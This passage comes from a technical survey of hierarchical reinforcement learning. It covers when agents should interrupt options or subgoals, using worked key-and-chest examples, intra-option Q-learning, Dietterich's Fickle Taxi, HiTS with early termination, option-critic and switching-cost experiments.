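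If we divide both sides by the expected number of steps and let $K$ grow, the left side approaches $r(\mu') - r(\mu)$. The right side goes to zero because the difference between two values stays bounded while the number of steps grows without bound.

Wan and colleagues assume that every option has a finite expected length and that, under any fixed policy, the agent ends up in the same recurring set of states wherever it starts. Their claim that any chance of an interruption strictly raises the average reward seems too strong because, as they point out, decisions in states the agent visits only a finite number of times do not affect the average. An interruption that happens only in such states adds a fixed amount to the total reward, and its effect on the average shrinks to zero as the total is divided by more and more time steps. The average strictly rises only if the agent keeps encountering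 interruptions.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem holds for any reward function, so it guarantees improvement on whichever reward the agent used to calculate its values. If the values date from before the chest lost its reward, interrupting improves the agent's performance on the old task. If the values mistakenly include a pseudo-reward, interrupting improves the sum of task reward and pseudo-reward. The agent is guaranteed to do better on the present task only if its values are correct for that task's reward.

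In practice, the values need not be exact, because only their order matters. With true values of −3 and 1, each estimate could be wrong by almost 2 points and the agent would still turn back. Sutton and colleagues report a preliminary experiment in which interruption worked nearly as well with crudely learned values as with exact ones.

Larger errors can prevent their own correction. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't cover an agent that is still learning, because its values are estimates from a finite number of samples and its policy over options keeps changing, which leaves no fixed $\mu$ to improve on. In the paper's counterexample, the agent has two options, B and G. G is worth 3/4, but an unlucky start leaves its estimate at 0. The agent therefore keeps running B and never collects the samples of G that would correct the estimate.

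In the theorem, interruption also changes only the point at which an option ends. The key option's policy and pseudo-reward stay the same, so the agent keeps the skill. But if an option takes a bad route, interruption doesn't fix the route and can only limit how far the agent follows it.

The theorem also does not supply new options. $V^\mu(s)$ is an average over the options available in $s$, so an agent with no better option will continue with its current one. Suppose the exit option could start only in the start cell. Two steps from the key, the agent would then have only the key option, and on the key's cell only the chest option. Both sides of the comparison would be −2 − 8 = −10, and the agent would keep going. If single steps were also among its options, it could walk back east to the start cell and take the exit, for a value of 1. The robot in Dietterich's two-door room has a similar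 problem, because the parent task could stop the subtask for leaving the room but could then only call the same subtask again.

The theorem assumes that switching carries no penalty and that the options are fixed. If each switch carried a penalty, the agent 2 steps from the key should turn back only if that penalty were below 4. Klissarov and colleagues warn that if the agent is still learning when its options should end, unrestricted interruption can reduce every option to a single step.

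### Learning option values at every step

An agent without a model has to learn the values it compares. The basic method corrects $Q(s,o)$ only when $o$ ends, and it works poorly with interruption because an option that the agent breaks off never reaches its natural end, so the agent doesn't see what continuing would have brought. Wan and colleagues therefore use interruption only with intra-option learning, which updates the values after every step.

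Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives $r$ and arrives in $s'$. For every option $o$ whose policy would also have chosen $a$ in $s$, intra-option Q-learning makes the update

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\,U(s',o) - Q(s,o)\,\right]$$

where

$$U(s',o) = (1-\beta(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta(s')\,\max_{o'} Q(s',o')$$

When the agent arrives in $s'$, the option either continues, which is worth $Q(s',o)$, or ends, and the agent can choose the best option available. $U$ is the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities. For the key option, $\beta$ is 0 on the way to the key, so each cell's value depends on the value of the next cell. On the key's cell, $\beta$ is 1, so the update uses the value of the best option from there.

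The formula uses only the action, the reward and the next state, whichever option the agent was running. These would have been the same under any option that chose the same action, so the agent can learn about all such options from a single step. For example, suppose the exit option goes east before it goes north. From the key's cell, with the key in hand, it takes the same first 4 steps as the chest option. An agent that walks those 4 steps on its way to the chest also learns about leaving by the exit.

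Sutton, Precup and Singh, in *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions*, tested this in a grid of four rooms, with options that led to the hallways. The agent picked single steps at random and never ran a hallway option, yet its estimates for all eight approached the correct values. A method that updates an option's value only when the option ends would have learned nothing about them. When the agent could also run the hallway options, intra-option learning was still faster than two methods of that kind.

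Sutton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge with probability 1 to the best values achievable with the given options, whichever options the agent runs. The key step is that the expected target of an update misses the correct value by at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the whole table. With $\gamma$ below 1, repeated updates therefore shrink the errors. The proof requires that the options' policies are deterministic, that termination depends only on the current state, and that the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often. Wan and colleagues later removed the first of these requirements by multiplying each update by

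$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s,o)}{\pi(a \mid s,o_{\text{run}})}$$

where $o_{\text{run}}$ is the option the agent is running. An option that would have been twice as likely to choose the action gets twice the correction.

The requirement to keep trying every action matters most for estimates that are too low, because they keep the agent away from the experience that would correct them. If the estimate is too high, the agent goes to the key and the chest and can correct it from what happens there. Suppose the agent has learned that the key option is worth −5, always breaks it off at once, and never explores. If someone then refills the chest, the agent won't find out, and its estimate will stay at −5 forever.

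### A stale value, two steps from the key

Now suppose the agent can interrupt at any step and has been told that the chest is empty, but it chooses using stored values that have not been recalculated. Two steps from the key, it still estimates the value of continuing at 10 and the value of the exit at 1, so it continues.

How many updates would correct this? In the simplest case, each one moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the true value of −3. The error starts at 13 and shrinks by a tenth each time, so after $n$ updates the estimate is

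$$-3 + 13 \times 0.9^n$$

After 11 updates it is about 1.08, just above the exit's 1. After 12 it is about 0.67, and the agent turns back.

Real learning takes longer because the target does not start at −3. The update for this cell uses the stored value of the next cell, which is also out of date. One step from the key, the old estimate is 11, so the target is −1 + 11 = 10. The agent already has 10 stored, so the update changes nothing. At first, only the update at the chest changes a value, and the correction has to spread back from there.

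With intra-option updates made in the order the agent travels, the correction spreads by one step per episode. The first episode after the change corrects only the last move before the chest, and the second corrects the move before that. The chest is 10 moves from the cell in question (2 to the key and 8 back east), so the estimate there first changes in the tenth episode. With $\alpha = 1$, it falls from 10 to −3 in one update. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each cell passes on only a tenth of the correction that reaches it, so the first change to arrive is a ten-billionth of the 20 points that the chest has lost. The fixed-target figure of 12 updates is therefore far too low.

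Learning only at the ends of options is faster in this case. In the earlier example with $\alpha = 1$, two trips were enough because each update spanned a whole option. With one-step updates and the same $\alpha$, the agent sets out for the key in twelve episodes before it learns to leave immediately. This does not contradict the four-room comparison, where the agent started from random places and had learned nothing yet. Intra-option learning makes more updates per trip, but each update carries a correction over a shorter distance.

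Option length has the same effect in planning. When Sutton and colleagues planned a route through the four rooms with single steps, each sweep through the states extended the region of accurate values by one cell. With the hallway options, two sweeps gave every state an accurate value. An agent with a correct model of the grid can use such sweeps to recalculate its values as soon as it learns about the chest, without making any wasted trips.

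### How long each kind of persistence lasts

An observer can't tell from one walk why the agent continues to the key, but later episodes give more information. The table assumes that the agent is 2 steps from the key when it learns the chest is empty, and that any leaked pseudo-reward is 10.

| Cause | Continuing against leaving | Later episodes | What ends the persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot interrupt | −3 against 1, but it cannot act on this | It leaves at once | The option reaches its own end |
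| Stale value | 10 against 1 | It sets out for the key until the estimate at the start falls below 3 | Experience or planning corrects the estimate |
| Leaked pseudo-reward | 7 against 1 | It fetches the key every time | Someone removes the leak |

This agent loses 4 points once because it cannot interrupt an option. A stale value makes it lose at least 8 points on every completed trip to the key, and the number of trips depends on the learning rate and on how far the correction has to spread. A leaked pseudo-reward of 10 also makes it lose 8 points per episode, even after it has learned to skip the chest.

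In a short experiment, a stale value is easy to mistake for a leak. With a learning rate of 0.1, both agents would still be fetching the key after ten episodes. To tell them apart, the observer has to wait until the estimates settle or make the agent recalculate its values from a correct model. Recalculation removes a stale value but leaves a leaked pseudo-reward in place if the planner counts it as reward.

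A small leak can also look like an inability to interrupt. The agent with a leak of 6 in the earlier example finishes the walk from 2 steps away but leaves at once in the next episode. An agent that has correct values but cannot interrupt behaves the same way. To tell them apart, an experimenter can start a new episode 2 steps from the key, with no option running. The agent with correct values can now choose, so it heads for the exit, while the agent with the leak walks to the key.

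## Simulations with given subgoals: what commitment costs

Simulations can measure how much an agent gains by interrupting its options, which the interruption theorem does not specify. In the experiments below, a designer supplies the subgoals, or at least decides what can count as one, and the researchers compare agents that always complete their options with agents that may stop early.

### Cutting corners in an unchanged task

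Committing to each option until it ends can lengthen an agent's route even when nothing in the task changes. Sutton and colleagues had an agent cross a two-dimensional space in steps of length 0.01, with a reward of −1 per step. Its options were seven controllers, each heading straight for its own landmark from anywhere within a circle around it. One landmark lies at the goal, so the agent can reach it by going from landmark to landmark. The best such route takes 600 steps. An agent that uses the same option values but may switch options at any step takes 474, because it cuts the corners. The best path when the agent chooses every step individually takes 425, so interruption removed 126 of the 175 excess steps without any new options.

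In a second experiment, which involves momentum, the agent has to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One controller brings the mass to rest at position 1, and the other can take over anywhere beyond 0.5 and bring it to rest at 2. Each controller stops only when position and velocity are both within 0.0001 of their targets. A committed agent therefore brakes almost to a standstill at 1 before accelerating again, and needs more than 200 steps to finish, compared with 121 for an interrupting agent.

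Most of this difference follows from the equations of motion. With the given friction and force, the mass's deviation from its resting point shrinks by roughly 9% per step, so either controller needs about 100 steps to settle to the required precision. The committed agent has to settle twice, although the task requires it to come to rest only at position 2.

Sutton and colleagues suggest that Leslie Kaelbling may have been the first to demonstrate this kind of gain, in 1993. Her method, which Dietterich describes and re-creates in MAXQ, works on a ten-by-ten grid with 12 landmarks and a random start and goal in each episode. It divides the grid into regions, each made up of the squares nearest to one landmark. To decide which landmark to head for, the agent adds up three costs:

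- the cost of reaching that landmark,
- the cost of travelling on, landmark by landmark, to the one nearest the goal,
- the cost of getting from there to the goal.

In Dietterich's example these come to 4 + 12 + 2 = 18, although the shortest path takes 10 moves. The estimate is too high because it is calculated as if the agent will visit every landmark on the route. The agent actually drops its current landmark and chooses again whenever it enters a new region. Until it reaches the goal's region, it is always heading for a landmark in another region, and it typically visits few of them.

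Kaelbling's agent considers switching only at the borders between regions, which takes very little computation but requires a task with a measure of distance. Dietterich's version considers it after every action and works in any task. On the same grid, switching early saved his agent about one action per episode on average. A learner without a hierarchy eventually saved about one more action per episode.

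Wan and colleagues tested interruption in a task that never ends. An agent in four connected rooms travels repeatedly from a start cell to a goal and receives a reward of 1 on each arrival. It can use only options that lead to hallways, and the goal is not in a hallway. The best committed strategy is to go to the lower hallway and then run options that move at random in the cells around it until the agent happens to reach the goal. An interrupting agent can go to the left hallway first, then head for the lower one and interrupt that option on the way, most likely in the cell just above the goal, where none of its options would have ended. The interrupting agent earned a higher average reward over 30 runs of 400,000 steps.

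### A passenger who changes destination

In the tasks so far, the agent could in principle have worked out beforehand where interrupting an option would help. Dietterich's Fickle Taxi adds an event that the agent can't predict. As in his original task, a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger at one of four special squares and delivers them to another. But each move now goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and slips left or right with probability 0.1 each. Once the taxi has picked up the passenger and moved one square away, the passenger chooses a new destination with probability 0.3. Dietterich added this change of destination so that a committed hierarchy could not follow the best policy.

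The subtask for delivering the passenger calls a subtask for navigating to the destination. If the passenger then changes the destination, a committed taxi must still reach the old one before the delivery subtask can call the navigation subtask again with the new one.

Suppose a taxi in an empty five-by-five grid without slips picks up the passenger in the north-east corner and heads for the north-west corner, 4 squares away. After one square, the passenger asks for the south-east corner instead. A taxi that turns round gets there in 5 moves, but a committed taxi takes 11, because it needs 3 to finish the first drive and 8 more to cross the grid. If every change of destination wasted 6 moves like this one, the average loss would be 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 moves per trip.

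Dietterich compared four learners:

- Flat Q-learning chooses single actions and has no hierarchy.
- Plain MAXQ-Q uses the hierarchy and runs every subtask to its end.
- MAXQ-Q with state abstraction also finishes its subtasks, but each subtask ignores the parts of the state that don't matter to it. For example, the best route to a square does not depend on whether the taxi is carrying a passenger.
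- MAXQ-Q with state abstraction and greedy execution gradually gains the freedom to leave a subtask early.

In greedy execution, the agent searches every path through the hierarchy, from the whole task down to a single action, and adds up the values along each path. It takes the action at the end of the path with the highest total, then searches again from the new state. The agent can therefore revise its choice at every level after every step. If the hierarchy has only one level of subtasks, this is the same as the interruption method of Sutton and colleagues with a check at every step.

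Dietterich proves that greedy execution cannot do worse than the committed policy $\pi$ if the values are correct:

$$V^{\pi}(s) \le V^{hg}(s) \le V^{hg*}(s)$$

$V^{hg}$ is the value of choosing greedily once and then returning to $\pi$, and $V^{hg*}$ is the value of choosing greedily at every step. The first inequality holds because the search includes the path that $\pi$ would have taken. The second holds because the agent gets another chance to improve its choice after each step. Greedy execution may still fall short of the best policy, and may not even improve on $\pi$, because the better action may not be available in the hierarchy at the point where the agent needs it.

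The greedy learner starts out fully committed. It can take at most $L$ single actions before control returns to the top of the hierarchy, where it can choose again. $L$ starts at 500 and falls by 10 with each trial until it reaches 1, so after about 50 trials the learner reconsiders at every step. Dietterich chose this schedule so that $L$ would reach 1 at about the time the learner stops exploring.

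He tuned each learner separately and averaged the results over 100 training runs. All three hierarchical learners did better than flat Q-learning at first, partly because the hierarchy rules out obvious mistakes such as trying to put down a passenger before picking one up. The hierarchical learner without state abstraction then fell behind because it had so many values to learn. After about 40,000 steps, the committed learner with state abstraction reached the best performance its hierarchy allows. Flat Q-learning needed about twice as long to reach that level but then continued to improve until it was optimal. The committed learner never became optimal because it responded too late to changes of destination.

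The greedy learner also reached optimal performance. Its results got worse for a while as $L$ fell, but it recovered quickly and still reached the committed learner's final level before the committed learner did. In this task, an agent could learn quickly with a hierarchy and avoid the permanent loss from commitment.

The committed taxi keeps driving to the old destination, but this isn't evidence that the agent values that destination. The state includes the passenger's current destination, and the taxi is always rewarded for delivering the passenger there, so the reward rule never changes. Passengers also change their destinations from the start of training, so the agent is used to such changes and has no old task reward to unlearn. The late response therefore reflects the effect of being unable to switch. The greedy learner uses the same subgoals and reached optimal performance, which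 it could not have done if it had kept driving to outdated destinations.

In the example of the key and the chest, this would correspond to a chest that is sometimes empty, with a light on top that is on only when the chest is full. An agent trained with the light would learn separate values for the two cases, so when the light went out, it would only need to be allowed to turn back. An agent that had always found the chest full would also have to revise its values, and the Fickle Taxi does not test how well an agent does that.

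### Why a sudden switch works badly

$L$ must be reduced gradually. Dietterich warns that if an agent learns with full commitment and then switches to greedy execution all at once, the results will be "quite bad". The proof that greedy execution helps requires accurate values, and a committed agent doesn't learn accurate values for choices it never makes.

His example is the subtask for delivering the passenger, which can call either the navigation subtask or the action of putting the passenger down. Delivery can start only when the passenger is in the taxi, and it usually starts right after pickup, with the taxi still on the pickup square. Putting the passenger down there usually fails. If the agent calls the navigation subtask, it makes its next choice when it arrives at the destination. It therefore learns the value of putting the passenger down on the four special squares and hardly anywhere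 else.

The navigation subtask doesn't have this problem. After each trip, the algorithm updates the value of navigating from every square along the way, so the agent has good estimates for continuing from any of them. Between pickup and destination, a newly greedy agent would have to compare a well-trained estimate for navigating with a nearly untrained estimate for putting the passenger down. In this experiment, the untrained values were close to the starting value of 0.123, which Dietterich picked because it is easy to recognize when debugging.

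Greedy execution from the start would cause the opposite problem, because the level above can't learn where a subtask ends if the agent keeps interrupting it. With a falling $L$, the agent first learns how its subtasks end and then, while it is still exploring, learns what the alternatives are worth partway through them. Performance dropped temporarily in this second stage because the agent visited states where it would never have made choices under full commitment.

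This also affects how to interpret a trained agent's behavior when an experimenter first lets it interrupt options. If the agent continues to a useless subgoal, it may have no usable estimate of the value of turning back. More training with interruption allowed would correct this, but would not remove a pseudo-reward that had leaked into the agent's choices.

### Subgoals that expire during execution

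Later researchers found the same difficulty in deep hierarchical agents, which use neural networks for their policies and values. In many of these agents, an upper network chooses a subgoal, such as a position, and a lower network learns to reach it. The designer supplies the range of possible subgoals, and the upper network learns which to choose.

Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, built three tasks in which timing matters. In Tennis2D, a robot arm with a racket has to return a ball to a target area. In Platforms, the agent has to set a platform moving at the right moment so that it can use it later. In Drawbridge, it has to unfurl a ship's sails so that the ship arrives just after the bridge opens. The ship cannot actively brake, and it loses all its momentum if it hits the closed bridge. In their method, HiTS, the upper network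 gives the lower one a subgoal and the number of steps after which it should be reached. After that many steps, the upper network chooses a new subgoal, even if the lower one has missed the last.

One of the agents that Gürtler and colleagues compared with HiTS also had times in its subgoals, but they were clock times within the episode. The upper network regained control only when the lower one succeeded or used up its allowance of actions. If the lower network missed the set time, it could no longer reach the subgoal but kept trying until the allowance ran out. Gürtler and colleagues describe this agent as "stuck". On Platforms it did worse than the same algorithm without clock times, which levelled off at a success rate of around 40%, while HiTS reached about 86%. Commitment explains only part of this gap. In the older algorithm, the same subgoals also led to different timing as the lower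 network learned to move faster, which made it harder for the upper network to learn.

HiTS still commits the agent to a subgoal until the chosen time has passed. *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2022) adds early termination to HiTS. After every step, the upper network generates a candidate subgoal, and the agent compares it with the current one. Both subgoals are generated with the same random numbers so that exploration noise alone doesn't trigger a switch.

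They tried two rules for when to switch. The first compares estimated values and ends the current subgoal $g$ in favour of the proposal $g'$ if

$$Q(s,g') - Q(s,g) > \alpha\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a running estimate of how much such values usually vary, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. This is stricter than the rule in the interruption theorem, which allows a switch for any gain at all. In the key example, a threshold of 5 would let the agent turn back when it is 3 steps from the key, where turning back gains 6. From 2 steps away the gain is only 4, so it would go on to the key even with perfect values. The threshold protects the agent from switching because of small errors in its estimates, but it also builds in a little persistence.

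The second rule compares the movement that each subgoal requires and ignores the subgoals' values. It divides the distance to each target by the time allowed to get an average velocity, and switches if the two velocities differ by more than the average of the two speeds. If the speeds are equal, it switches when the directions differ by more than 60 degrees. The rule never checks whether the new subgoal is worth more, so it depends on the upper network proposing good subgoals.

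To test the rules, Bortkiewicz and colleagues made Drawbridge and Platforms unpredictable. In the new Drawbridge, the bridge opened at step 400, 500 or 600. In the new Platforms, the active platform had a 0.005 probability of freezing at each step and could freeze at most twice. Both forms of early termination had considerably higher success rates than HiTS on these tasks. Early termination did better in four of the seven tasks overall, including the original Drawbridge, where nothing unexpected happens. Its success rate there was nearly perfect.

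Early termination also required a change in how the upper network discounts rewards. Usually it discounts once per subgoal. If it also controls how long subgoals last, it can make a future penalty look smaller by setting more, shorter subgoals before the penalty. Bortkiewicz and colleagues therefore discounted by elapsed time. When they made only this change to HiTS, performance didn't consistently improve, so the gains probably came from dropping subgoals early.

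The timing of the interruptions supports this explanation for Drawbridge. In 500 episodes for each of five trained models, many interruptions came within 100 steps after the bridge began to open. The ship can pass only after 63 of those steps, so an immediate reaction would have been too early. On Platforms, the interruptions were spread much more evenly after a freeze, which is weaker evidence that the agent was responding to it. The paper suggests that a frozen platform may not call for a new subgoal until some time later.

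Li, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Interrupt*, had earlier tested interruption with options that the designer specified completely. Their agent moved through four rooms to a goal hallway, using options for reaching the hallways, and learned only which option to choose and when to end it. In the ordinary version of the task, the best policy never ends an option early, and being able to do so slowed learning. An agent committed to finishing each option needed 4 episodes of training to bring its average episode below 20 steps, while the interrupting agent needed 21. After 1,000 episodes they were close, at 10.85 steps for the committed agent and 9.97 for the interrupting agent.

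Much of the early difference probably comes from the termination functions' starting weights. These were all zero, which gives a 0.5 probability of stopping after every step. An untrained option therefore lasted 2 steps on average, unless it reached its hallway first. Before any training, episodes took 62.59 steps with these terminations and 22.56 without them.

Li and colleagues then blocked one of the three other hallways at random for up to 20 steps. After about 200 episodes, the interrupting agent had shorter episodes than the committed one, and its options were much shorter on average. It had learned to leave an option when the hallway ahead was blocked. As in the Fickle Taxi, the agent had to change its route while the goal and its reward stayed the same.

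### Choosing when to commit

These results suggest that the best amount of commitment may differ between training and use. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this explicit by giving each subtask two termination functions, one that defines the subtask's training objective and one that decides when the agent leaves the subtask. The paper argues that researchers have largely overlooked the second function, which can differ among the policy that gathers training data, the policy being learned and the policy finally used. Dietterich's falling limit is an early example, since the subtasks keep their definitions while the agent becomes freer to leave them.

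When an agent commits fully to each subgoal during training, every attempt gives a clear result. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) relies on this. Its lower-level policy follows a path of waypoints until it terminates, and the attempt counts as a failure if the agent is not close enough to the subgoal at that point. An agent that often changed subgoals halfway would learn less about which ones it can reach. Dietterich gives the same reason for beginning with long commitments.

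Other recent systems reconsider their plans when something goes wrong. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) tests a two-level robot policy on the CALVIN manipulation benchmark, with and without replanning from failed states. Without replanning, performance fell by 6% for the initial policy, but by only 3% after three rounds of further training. The paper attributes the smaller drop to better initial plans. These figures measure the value of recovering from errors in a fixed task, and could underestimate the value of replanning when the task changes.

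The two situations are easier to separate in *EMERGE-Policy* (2026), where a robot's main agent divides an instruction into subgoals, each with a criterion for completion. The agent checks the criterion after each attempt. If the attempt failed, it adds a recovery subgoal and returns to the original plan once that succeeds. If recovery fails several times in a row, it revises the plan. This procedure responds to subgoals that the robot cannot achieve, but not to subgoals that are easy to achieve and no longer worth achieving. An agent that fetched the key to an empty chest would pass a check on whether it has the key. To catch this mistake, the agent has to assess what the subgoal still contributes to the task.

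That requires a value for continuing from the middle of a subgoal, measured in task reward. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, train such values in a deep agent. The upper network still chooses a subgoal only every $H$ steps, but the agent learns at every step in between. It estimates $V_t(s,G,g)$, the expected task reward if it pursues subgoal $g$ for the remaining $t$ steps and then chooses again, where $G$ is the overall goal. When $t>1$, each update uses the value of continuing with $t-1$ steps left. At $t=1$, it uses the value of the next subgoal the upper network would choose.

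These values count only the task reward, not the reward that trains the lower network. Over five paired runs on AntFall, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to move and manipulate objects, the method succeeded in 32.8% of episodes, compared with 9.6% for HIRO, an established algorithm. The schedule was the same, so this gain came from better estimates, not from dropping subgoals early. An agent with such estimates could also compare its current subgoal with a new one at any step, as the interruption rule requires.

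## Simulations with learned options: how much commitment to keep

In the experiments so far, a designer decided what could count as a subgoal, and often when an option should end. An agent can instead learn its options from the task reward alone. It then has no pseudo-reward that could distort its choices, but it also has little reason to stay with any option for long. Researchers have had to find ways to make agents stay with their options longer, and it isn't obvious how much commitment an agent should have.

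### Learning when to stop

In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016), the designer chooses only the number of options. The agent simultaneously learns each option's policy and termination function, and the policy over options, to maximize the task reward.

To learn when an option should end, the agent has to know how a small change in the termination probability affects its return. Suppose it arrives in state $s$ while running option $o$. The arrival is worth the average $U$ from intra-option learning, which, with $\beta_o(s)$ for the probability that $o$ ends in $s$, can be written as

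$$U(s,o) = Q(s,o) - \beta_o(s)\,A(s,o)$$

where $A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$ is the advantage of continuing over choosing again. If the advantage is negative, a higher $\beta$ makes the arrival worth more. Two steps from the key, with the chest empty, the advantage is −3 − 1 = −4, so raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.4.

Bacon and colleagues prove that the gradient of the whole return is a sum of such effects. If $\vartheta$ stands for the parameters of the termination functions,

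$$\frac{\partial\,\text{return}}{\partial \vartheta} = -\sum_{s,o} w(s,o)\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s)}{\partial \vartheta}\,A(s,o)$$

The weight $w(s,o)$ measures how often the agent arrives in $s$ with $o$ running, with later arrivals counting for less. In practice, the agent makes a small update on each arrival. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes the opposite case, where the current option is worth more than a newly selected one, so the update lowers the termination probability and the option lasts longer.

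The interruption theorem uses the same comparison of two values, but there the agent stops as soon as continuing is worse. Here the agent only becomes a little more likely to stop next time, so learning to stop can be slow. The termination function is usually a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. Suppose $\beta$ has fallen to 0.01 in a cell two steps from the key by the time the chest loses its value. If that cell has its own parameter and the agent's option values are correct at once, $\beta$ needs about 270 updates to reach 0.5 with a step size of 0.1. The agent will rarely make that many, because with correct values it stops choosing the key option. But if it learns about the chest halfway through a walk, it will almost certainly finish that walk.

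### Why learned options shrink

If the policy over options always picks the option with the highest value, $V(s)$ is that highest value, and no option can have a positive advantage. The update then raises $\beta$ when another option has a higher value than the current one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Errors in the estimates make this worse. Suppose two options both lead straight to the key and are worth the same. The update raises $\beta$ for the current option whenever an error makes the other look better, but leaves it unchanged when an error makes the current option look better, because the advantage is then zero. Over many visits $\beta$ drifts upwards, although switching between these options gains nothing. A policy over options that sometimes explores gives the best option a slightly positive advantage, which lowers $\beta$, but only weakly where the options are worth nearly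 the same.

Bacon and colleagues expected their options to shrink, because single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. The return does not favour a long option over a series of short ones. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) concludes that options trained only for return will tend to disappear in the long run. In the Atari games of *When Waiting is not an Option*, without a countermeasure, the termination probability quickly rose to 100%, so each option lasted a single step.

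Collapsing options to one step removes the persistence that comes from being unable to interrupt them, but it doesn't correct stale values. The agent also loses the benefits of options, since it has to make a full choice at every step and no longer explores by following one course for a while.

### A goal that moves

Bacon and colleagues tested how well an agent with learned options adapts when its task changes. The agent started each episode in a random cell of four connected rooms and received a reward of 1 for reaching the east doorway. The discount factor was 0.99. Each move failed with probability 1/3, in which case the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell. After 1,000 episodes, the goal moved to a random place in the lower right room.

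Bacon and colleagues compared agents that had four or eight options with two learners that used only single actions: a standard actor-critic method and SARSA, a relative of Q-learning. Across 350 runs, the agents with options recovered faster after the move. They had also learned the original task about as fast as the other learners, even though they had to build their options from scratch. The paper shows the recovery as learning curves without giving recovery times, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

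The learned options were most likely to end near doorways, where designers usually place subgoals by hand. This may explain some of the faster recovery, since a route to a doorway is useful for many goals. But this is a mild test of persistence. The east doorway opens into the lower right room, so an agent that starts in the upper right room and heads for the old goal is also on its way to the new one. In the key example, by contrast, every step towards the key takes the agent further from the exit.

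The experiment also doesn't separate reusing an option from relearning it, because every part of the agent kept learning after the move. An option-critic agent has no separate target that would preserve an old skill. If the chest became worthless, an option that used to fetch the key would gradually change to do whatever the new task rewards. This limits how long the old behavior persists, but the agent might have to learn to fetch the key again if the chest fills up. Bacon and colleagues moved the goal only once, so they did not measure what returning to an old task would require. By contrast, the reward-respecting options of Sutton and colleagues keep the skill through a period in which it is useless.

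### Making a switch harder

Before the option-critic, Comanici and Precup (2010) used gradients to learn only when to switch between behaviours that a designer supplied. The probability of ending a behaviour was a logistic function of features added up since the behaviour began, so it could depend on what had happened along the way as well as on the current state. Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor point out in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options* (2014) that the method needs a larger state space and finds termination conditions that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves them.

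Mankowitz and colleagues' method also keeps the options' policies fixed and changes only where the options end. Sutton and colleagues had proved that one round of interruption helps. Mankowitz and colleagues alternate between recalculating the values and applying the interruption rule, and prove that this converges to the best values achievable by changing only where the given options end. More than one round can be necessary because the first interruptions change the values of the other options. In one of their experiments, performance did not improve until the second round.

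Repeated interruption makes options shorter and shorter, so they add a penalty that depends on $t$, the number of steps the option has been running. The agent ends the option only if

$$Q(s,o) < V(s) - \lambda^t R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The penalty protects an option most strongly just after it starts. As a rough illustration, let $R_{\max}$ be 20 in the key example. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalties after 1, 2 and 3 steps are 10, 5 and 2.5. Turning back at those points would gain 6, 4 and 2, so the agent always goes on to the key. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the penalty after 2 steps is only 1.8, and an agent that learns about the chest there turns back.

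The penalty applies only to new interruptions. If it also applied to keeping existing ones, the method could alternate forever between two sets of options. Even so, the method is no longer guaranteed to converge to the global optimum, only to a local one.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested the method on bus routes in a grid city. The four original options ran north, south, east and west and never ended, so a passenger could not get from home to a shopping centre because the trip required a turn. Each interruption added a bus stop. Without a penalty, the planner found an optimal route with many stops. With a constant penalty of 0.05, it committed to options for longer and found a route that had fewer stops and was still optimal.

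In the second test, an agent had to decide when to restock a warehouse. An order cost 20 plus 0.2 per unit, while running out of stock cost 100 plus 10 for each missing unit. The two original options, restocking and waiting, never ended. The unpenalized method learned the best times to restock. Larger values of $\lambda$ gave longer options and faster convergence, but lower reward.

### Charging for deliberation

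*When Waiting is not an Option* gives a reason for preferring long options. Choosing an option uses time and computation, so each switch should carry a cost, $\eta$. If options last ten steps on average and there is no discounting, the cost is $\eta/10$ per step, while one-step options incur the full $\eta$ at every step. The cost changes the termination update by adding $\eta$ to the advantage:

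$$A(s,o) + \eta$$

The update now lengthens an option unless another option is better by more than $\eta$. Like the threshold that Bortkiewicz and colleagues used, the margin also guards against errors in the estimates. Bacon and colleagues had already used a margin of 0.01 for their Atari agents, without deriving it from a cost.

The paper tries two ways of counting the switching cost. The first counts only the next switch. This cost affects when an option ends, but the option values still measure only task reward, much as MAXQ-Q keeps pseudo-rewards out of the values its parent tasks use. The second counts all future switches, discounted like rewards, so the values the agent compares also include switching costs.

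The agents played four Atari games, with nine cost settings and one without any cost. These are some of the final scores:

| Cost counted | $\eta$ | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| Next switch | 0.020 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| All future switches | 0.005 | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| All future switches | 0.010 | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
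| All future switches | 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |

With a cost, 27 of the 36 scores were higher than the score for the same game without one. Four of the nine settings improved the scores in all four games. But the scores don't rise or fall steadily with $\eta$, and the paper's table doesn't show how much they vary between training runs, so we can't tell from it which cost is best. The effect on option length is clearer. Higher costs quickly lowered the termination probability, and in Amidar, where the player moves through a grid of paths, the agent kept an option along a path and ended it at certain intersections.

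### Committing in training without paying for it later

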